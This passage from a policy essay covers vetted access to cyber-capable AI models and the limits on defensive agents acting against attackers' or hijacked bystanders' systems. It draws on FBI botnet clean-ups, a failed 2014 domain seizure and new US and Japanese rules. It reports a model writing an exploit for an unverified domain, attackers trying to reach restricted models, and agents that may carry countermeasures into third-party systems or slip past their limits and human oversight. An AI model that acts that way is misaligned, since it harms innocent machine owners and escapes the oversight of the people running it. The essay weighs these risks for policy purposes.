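Developers can control who uses the models on their own servers, so OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable or most permissive cyber models to approved users. This addresses false claims of authority more directly than a refusal does, because users must prove who they are.

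OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. It checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a limited set of organisations models that refuse fewer requests. The current version, Daybreak, has had two levels since August. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for penetration testing, under close monitoring.

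According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests in a test of advanced hacking tasks, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary Sol and 2% for the Blue version. So a defender who passes the checks for Blue gains almost nothing on such tasks, though Blue isn't meant for them. CyberScoop describes the same figures as the share of tasks completed. Even so, most of the gap probably comes from refusals, because a model as capable as Sol is unlikely to have attempted the tasks and failed 98.5% of the time.

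Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its Mythos models, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that by June about 200 groups had access, in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. In October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three access levels and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest Mythos model is also open only to vetted organisations.

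OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes mainly verify the person or organisation. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional reason, and warns in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Anthropic has required Glasswing members to protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security standards, according to SecurityWeek. A hospital could satisfy all these conditions and then use the model against a small firm's web server.

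Checks on the target are weaker. OpenAI says that its filters still block vetted users from exploiting third-party systems, but a filter can use only the information in the conversation. In another demonstration from its May post, a user asked for the React exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. The version of GPT-5.5 for vetted users declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack any domain it was given and tried it on a local test server. The exchange includes no proof that the user owned the domain. The domain was a placeholder, and OpenAI may make other checks before it grants access to that model, but the demonstration suggests that the user's approved status mattered more than who owned the website.

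OpenAI acknowledges the gap, saying that widening access responsibly will take greater confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission, as well as who they are. Since August it has also worked through security companies that test their own customers' systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the safeguards for this work "can include" a defined testing scope, depending on the job. These jobs come closest to the hospital's rule because the security company agrees the limits with the customer. But the security company, not OpenAI, is responsible for checking that the customer is entitled to agree to them.

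A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions either. One of the undergraduates who searched for flaws in security equipment had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. His professional background was real, so he might have passed a check on it.

Vetting seems to have kept attackers from using the strongest models. Anthropic's September report covers eight months of misuse and includes no hacking with a Mythos model. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But the hackers in that report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were available to anyone. Restricting the best model denies attackers its extra ability, but they can still use models that were good enough for stealing a terabyte of data from one company.

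Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to log in with methods that resist phishing, in which a fake page captures a password. Organisations may instead confirm that their own login system uses such methods. These methods don't stop an intruder who copies a working key from a program's settings, because the key gives access without a login.

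### Defenders left outside

Many honest defenders don't have access. OpenAI acknowledges this in explaining why it enlisted the security companies, and Axios reports that defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. A hospital technician who follows the rules is refused and has to apply for access, while an attacker can lie to a model, steal a key or download a model without safeguards.

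Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the worry that two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Access can also end suddenly. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for every Glasswing partner on 12 June, ten days after news of the expansion to about 200 groups. Anthropic was widening access again by August, but a hospital that relied on the model for its night-time defence would have needed a replacement at once.

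How strict the vetting should be depends on how much harm one hostile user can do. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them hostile. A moderate check turns away 95% of the hostile applicants and 10% of the honest ones, and a strict check turns away 99% and 40%:

| Check | Hostile applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 999 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 3,996 |

The strict check keeps out an extra 0.4 hostile users on average, but it also denies access to 2,997 honest ones. It is justified only if one hostile user does more harm than about 7,500 defenders would prevent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why several levels of access make sense. The strict check might be justified for a model that can break into well-defended systems unaided, but almost certainly not for one that reviews code.

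The refused applicants would more often be small organisations such as clinics, which lack the lawyers, security teams and people to fill in forms that large companies have. Both developers have put money into this problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the commitment is mainly for defenders with few resources, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Just Security warns that money alone may not help, because an organisation that can't keep up with its existing tools gains little from another one.

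Anthropic also lets business customers use Mythos to scan their own code for flaws and suggest patches, without giving them a general hacking agent. This restricts what the model can do more than who can use it, so it can reach many more organisations. Code scanning wouldn't have helped the small firm with the hijacked web server, which probably wrote little of the software it runs and may have nobody to install a patch. That firm's best hope is that its hosting company has access to Mythos and uses it.

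## Acting on attackers' and bystanders' systems

Until somebody cleans the small firm's web server, the attacker can keep using it against the hospital and anyone else. If the hospital's agent entered the server and deleted the attacker's tools, that would be hacking back, which means entering or damaging systems that an attacker owns or is using, without the owner's consent. An agent that can break into the hospital's own machines as a test might also be able to break into this server, so by forbidding hacking back, the hospital gives up a possible way to stop the attacker from using it.

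### What the hospital can do without breaking in

The delays below are estimates, apart from the court order, which is based on a 2014 case described later.

| Option | Who has to act | Likely delay | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the server at the firewall | Hospital's agent | Seconds | The attacker can switch to another server |
| Cancel the stolen passwords | Hospital's agent, then staff | Minutes to hours | The attacker still has the server |
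| Telephone the firm | Its owner | Minutes to days | The firm may have nobody who can clean the server |
| Ask the hosting company to suspend the server | Hosting company | Hours to days | The firm's website goes offline |
| Ask a civil court for an order | A judge, then whoever controls the names or addresses | A week or more | The attacker may have moved on |
| Report the attack to the FBI | The FBI, and a judge if agents need to enter the server | Days to months | The FBI may have bigger cases |

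If the firm's owner answers the phone, the hospital can ask for consent to clean the server. If the owner agrees, the server becomes allied infrastructure for that one job, and the agent may clean it as long as the hosting company's terms allow. At three in the morning, the hospital is probably better off calling the hosting company, which may have staff on duty and the right to suspend the server.

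Even a hosting company that responds promptly may be too slow to stop an attack. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that attackers using an automated tool sometimes went from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's advice for attacks this fast includes two steps a hospital can take within its own systems: deciding beforehand who can act in an emergency, and cutting off the attacker's access after an account takeover.

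The limit does the most harm when stolen data is on someone else's machine. Suppose the agent sees 2,000 patient records leave the hospital for the small firm's server, and the attacker will probably move them within the hour. Deleting them there might protect those patients. But the hospital couldn't tell whether the attacker had already made another copy, and the agent might delete the wrong files from an innocent business. Deleting the records would also be a crime in the United States. Raghavan and colleagues list retrieving data from an attacker's network among the acts the hacking law forbids, whatever the motive.

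### The case for going further

People who want to loosen the limit mostly make three claims. By far the strongest is that some attack networks can only be dismantled from within. The other two are that attacks move faster than requests for help, and that defending only owned or allied systems does the attacker no harm.

Attacks are getting faster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 stole data four times as quickly as a year earlier. But speed is mainly a reason to cut the connection, which the hospital can do from its own end in seconds. Breaking into the server could easily take longer than a phone call. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude could take hours to find and exploit a single flaw. Newer models are probably quicker, but they still have to find a way in.

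Working out who is behind an attack is slower still. Attackers often route their work through hijacked company servers, university networks and personal devices, so an agent that traced the attack back from the small firm's server might well reach another victim. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that separating criminal groups from state ones could take months of intelligence work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) quotes panellist Jason Kikta calling it "farcical" to think that private companies are better at this than the National Security Agency. He is probably right about naming the government or gang responsible, but may be less right about identifying the machines used, because large email and cloud companies see attacks on their own networks that an intelligence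 agency may not.

Requests for help could also get faster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of agent-run attacks and coordinate their response. Each participant could then act on its own systems. The exchange is only a proposal, so it can't help the hospital now.

The claim that acting on attackers' systems hurts them more than blocking them is partly true. A firewall block delays an attacker for the few minutes it takes to switch servers, whereas wiping a server he owns could deprive him of his tools and the data he has stolen. He might also retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, according to Raghavan and colleagues. A hospital can't count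 on attackers backing down when they learn who it is. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* raises the wider worry that operations against criminal groups could escalate the campaigns that hostile governments run alongside them.

There is little evidence on whether any of this changes attackers' behaviour. A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. If that still holds, it weakens the argument that striking back causes escalation about as much as the argument that it deters attacks. But the data predate AI agents, and criminals who want money may respond differently from states. Jeff Gray, who leads incident response training with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thinks letting private firms strike back is strategically sound but expects a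 short-term rise in attacks, according to Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*.

The remaining case is botnets, which are networks of infected computers. A botnet can contain hundreds of thousands of machines whose owners don't know they are infected. Blocking the machines protects only one victim at a time, and contacting every owner is impractical. Sometimes a defender can instead send the malware a command to delete itself. But the infected machines belong to bystanders, often in many countries, and one country's court can't make entry lawful in another. The case for sending the command is therefore a case for letting defenders enter innocent people's computers. This is among the last powers a private agent should take for itself, though courts have granted it in narrow forms.

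### Two FBI clean-ups and a seizure that went wrong

In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, and left web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small file that lets an outsider send commands to a server. Microsoft released patches on 2 March and many owners removed the files, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April. A federal court in Texas then gave the FBI a warrant to enter those servers without asking the owners. The FBI sent commands through each web shell to copy it as evidence and then delete it.

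The operation did what the warrant allowed, which was fairly little. The FBI didn't patch the flaws or look for other malware, so an owner who assumed it had fixed everything could have been hacked again the next day. The owners also learned of the entry only afterwards, many of them from an FBI email that a careful person might well have taken for a scam.

The second operation dealt with PlugX, malware that gave hackers control of Windows computers. The US Justice Department linked the hackers to the Chinese government. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over the internet address of a server that controlled one version of PlugX, for about $7. Infected computers kept contacting that address for commands. Sekoia and French police found that they could reply with a command, built into PlugX, that made the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that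 it didn't affect anything else on the computers. The FBI then removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first issued in August 2024.

The operation carried unusually little risk of affecting the wrong computers, because a computer without PlugX wouldn't have responded to the command. But it was slow, with eleven months passing between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the first American warrant. It was also incomplete. This version of PlugX spread through USB sticks, which the command couldn't clean, so an infected stick could reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia had a more thorough method but thought it riskier for people's files. It offered other governments the means to clean computers in their own countries and left the decision to them.

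Microsoft's seizure of domains from No-IP in 2014 went much worse. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a machine whose address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that criminals were controlling malware through more than 18,000 of these names. It asked for an order on 19 June without No-IP present, got one on 26 June, and took over more than 20 of the company's domains on 30 June. Microsoft meant to block the malicious names and let everything else through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. According to No-IP, about four million names stopped working properly. If that figure is right, the malicious share was tiny:

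malicious share = 18,000 / 4,000,000 ≈ 0.45%

Microsoft returned the domains within days and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. The court order allowed Microsoft to act, but nobody had adequately tested whether Microsoft's servers could handle the load. The judge might have asked about this if the court had heard from No-IP first.

Raghavan and colleagues still class civil orders as low risk, and they mention that Google used one in 2026 to remove dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through people's home connections. Their rating mostly reflects legal risk to the company that acts, rather than harm to bystanders such as the No-IP customers who lost their connections in 2014.

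### Who could authorise entry

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have given victims the most discretion. Representative Tom Graves introduced it in 2017 and again in 2019, but it never became law. It would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's activity. A victim would have had to notify the FBI and wait for a reply, but the reply only had to confirm receipt. The defence wouldn't have covered breaking into an intermediary's computer, one that the attacker used but didn't own, so the hospital still couldn't have entered the small firm's server. Anyone harmed could still have sued.

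Japan instead gave officials the power to act on these systems. Its parliament passed laws in May 2025 that allow designated police officers to order the administrator of a computer used in a serious attack to act, or to neutralise the threat themselves. The prime minister can bring in the armed forces against the most sophisticated attacks. An independent commission normally approves each entry beforehand, but in an emergency officials can report to it afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister about computers abroad. The powers depend on the computer's role in the attack, so they can cover a hijacked server even if its owner is innocent. The laws make no separate provision for AI agents and do not allow a private hospital to enter other people's computers.

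The US presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 12 August 2026) creates a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. A director from the Justice Department and another from the Department of Homeland Security must both review each proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company may also have to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

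The memorandum is looser than CSIS's reading, which forbids action against groups associated with a state. The text excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and it presumes that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some of its orders from a government therefore remains a permissible target. The presumption avoids months of attribution work but raises the chance of hitting a group that a foreign state will defend.

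Bystanders get uneven protection. If the small firm's server were in the United States and a company hit it by mistake, the company would have to stop and report the mistake immediately. If the server were in Portugal, the memorandum's rule that operations may target only criminal groups ought to help, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether a hijacked server counts as the group's system or the firm's. The duty to stop applies to activity outside the approved operation, so hitting a server that the directors had approved by mistake wouldn't necessarily trigger it. Portuguese law would apply in any case. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the Institute for Security and Technology's panel that companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

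Companies' legal protection at home is also uncertain. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) explains that the programme appears to rely on an exemption in the hacking law for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a private company working for such an agency. The detailed procedures were due by 11 October, but four days later *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved.

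The memorandum never mentions AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in it excludes agents, and predicts that the administration will be open to using them. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) says that the memorandum encourages automation. The relevant clause directs the government's coordinating centre to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, which seems to mean administrative work rather than attacks. Whether agents may carry out the operations is an open question.

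Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, takes a middle position in an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. He wants governments to authorise limited kinds of defensive action in advance, such as blocking connections, revoking credentials, isolating systems and redirecting traffic, because these have to happen almost instantly. Entering an adversary's systems, or a third country's, would need a government's authorisation. A hospital would be under close to the same limit as it is now, but a government could authorise exceptions. Baldoni says less about a stranger's server in the same country, but he wants public authorities to take over whenever containment needs more than the pre-approved measures.

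Each position would give an autonomous agent a different permission:

| Position | Attacker's own system | Hijacked bystander's system | What an agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned and allied systems only | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the owner consents | Listed operations on owned and allied systems |
| The failed US bill | Victim may enter after the FBI acknowledges notice | No break-in | Possibly enter, once the FBI has replied |
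| Japan's law | Officials may neutralise it | Officials may neutralise it | Nothing new for a private agent |
| US memorandum | Vetted company may enter with written approval | Must stop if hit by mistake in the US; unclear abroad | At most, carry out an approved operation |
| Baldoni's proposal | Government decides | Government decides | Block, revoke, isolate and redirect at home |

Japan's law, the memorandum and Baldoni's proposal still require valid authority, as the permission rule does, but they let a government grant it when the owner hasn't. The failed bill would have weakened that requirement, because a defence against prosecution protects the hospital only after it has acted and gives it no authority over the machine.

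### When no person selects the target

All these positions assume that somebody looks at a particular target and decides to act on it. An agent could make that choice itself, thousands of times, and a small error rate would then do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 machines attack the hospital in a year, of which attackers own 50 and have hijacked the other 950. The agent correctly recognises 90% of the attackers' own machines and mistakes only 5% of the hijacked ones for theirs:

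attackers' machines selected = 50 × 0.90 = 45

bystanders' machines selected = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

More than half of the agent's targets would belong to innocent people, even though it judged about 95% of the machines correctly. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever hijacked machines greatly outnumber the attackers' own. A person checking each target could catch some of these mistakes if their evidence didn't come from the agent.

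Checking each target uses up the agent's speed, however. If the memorandum's two directors spent 20 minutes together on each proposal, they could approve 24 in an eight-hour day:

proposals per day = (8 × 60) / 20 = 24

An agent working through a botnet could propose thousands of actions. Nick Leiserson, another member of the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, sees a similar trade-off even without agents. The government has to make sure that a company doesn't disrupt somebody else's investigation, which takes up the time that hiring the company was supposed to save.

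The directors could get round this by approving a description instead of a list, for example "servers that control this malware". Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum doesn't define the "operations packages" that the directors approve, so its wording may allow this. The agent would then select every target, and the written approval would cover machines that no person had looked at.

Approving a description of the target machines isn't always reckless. The PlugX warrants did roughly this, since infected computers could be identified by their contact with the control server. But that operation used a fixed technical test and one command that the FBI had tried beforehand, so no language model had to judge whose machine it was or improvise a way in. A description such as "systems belonging to the gang" would require the sort of judgement that models got wrong in the 2026 incidents. If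 governments do let agents act on other people's machines, they should copy the PlugX design.

AI agents also make the duty to stop and report mistakes harder to meet. Under the memorandum, the duty applies once a company "discovers" that an operation has gone too far. But an agent that mistakes a bystander for an attacker does not recognize its error, and its operators may find out only after it has moved on to many other machines. Just Security therefore recommends real-time monitoring, a way to shut the agent down, testing on cyber ranges, and a narrower set of targets for AI operations. Narrowing the targets would probably protect bystanders most, because it applies before any damage happens.

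Cooper and Chertoff argue that when a company's agent bypasses its limits or human oversight, it is by definition outside government supervision, and the company could then face significant liability. Raghavan and colleagues describe an ordinary defensive agent that scans its own network, finds a server that an attacker has taken over, and carries its approved countermeasures across the boundary into a third party's system. If the hospital's agent did this, the hospital might have to answer for it in court, even though nobody told the agent to hack back.
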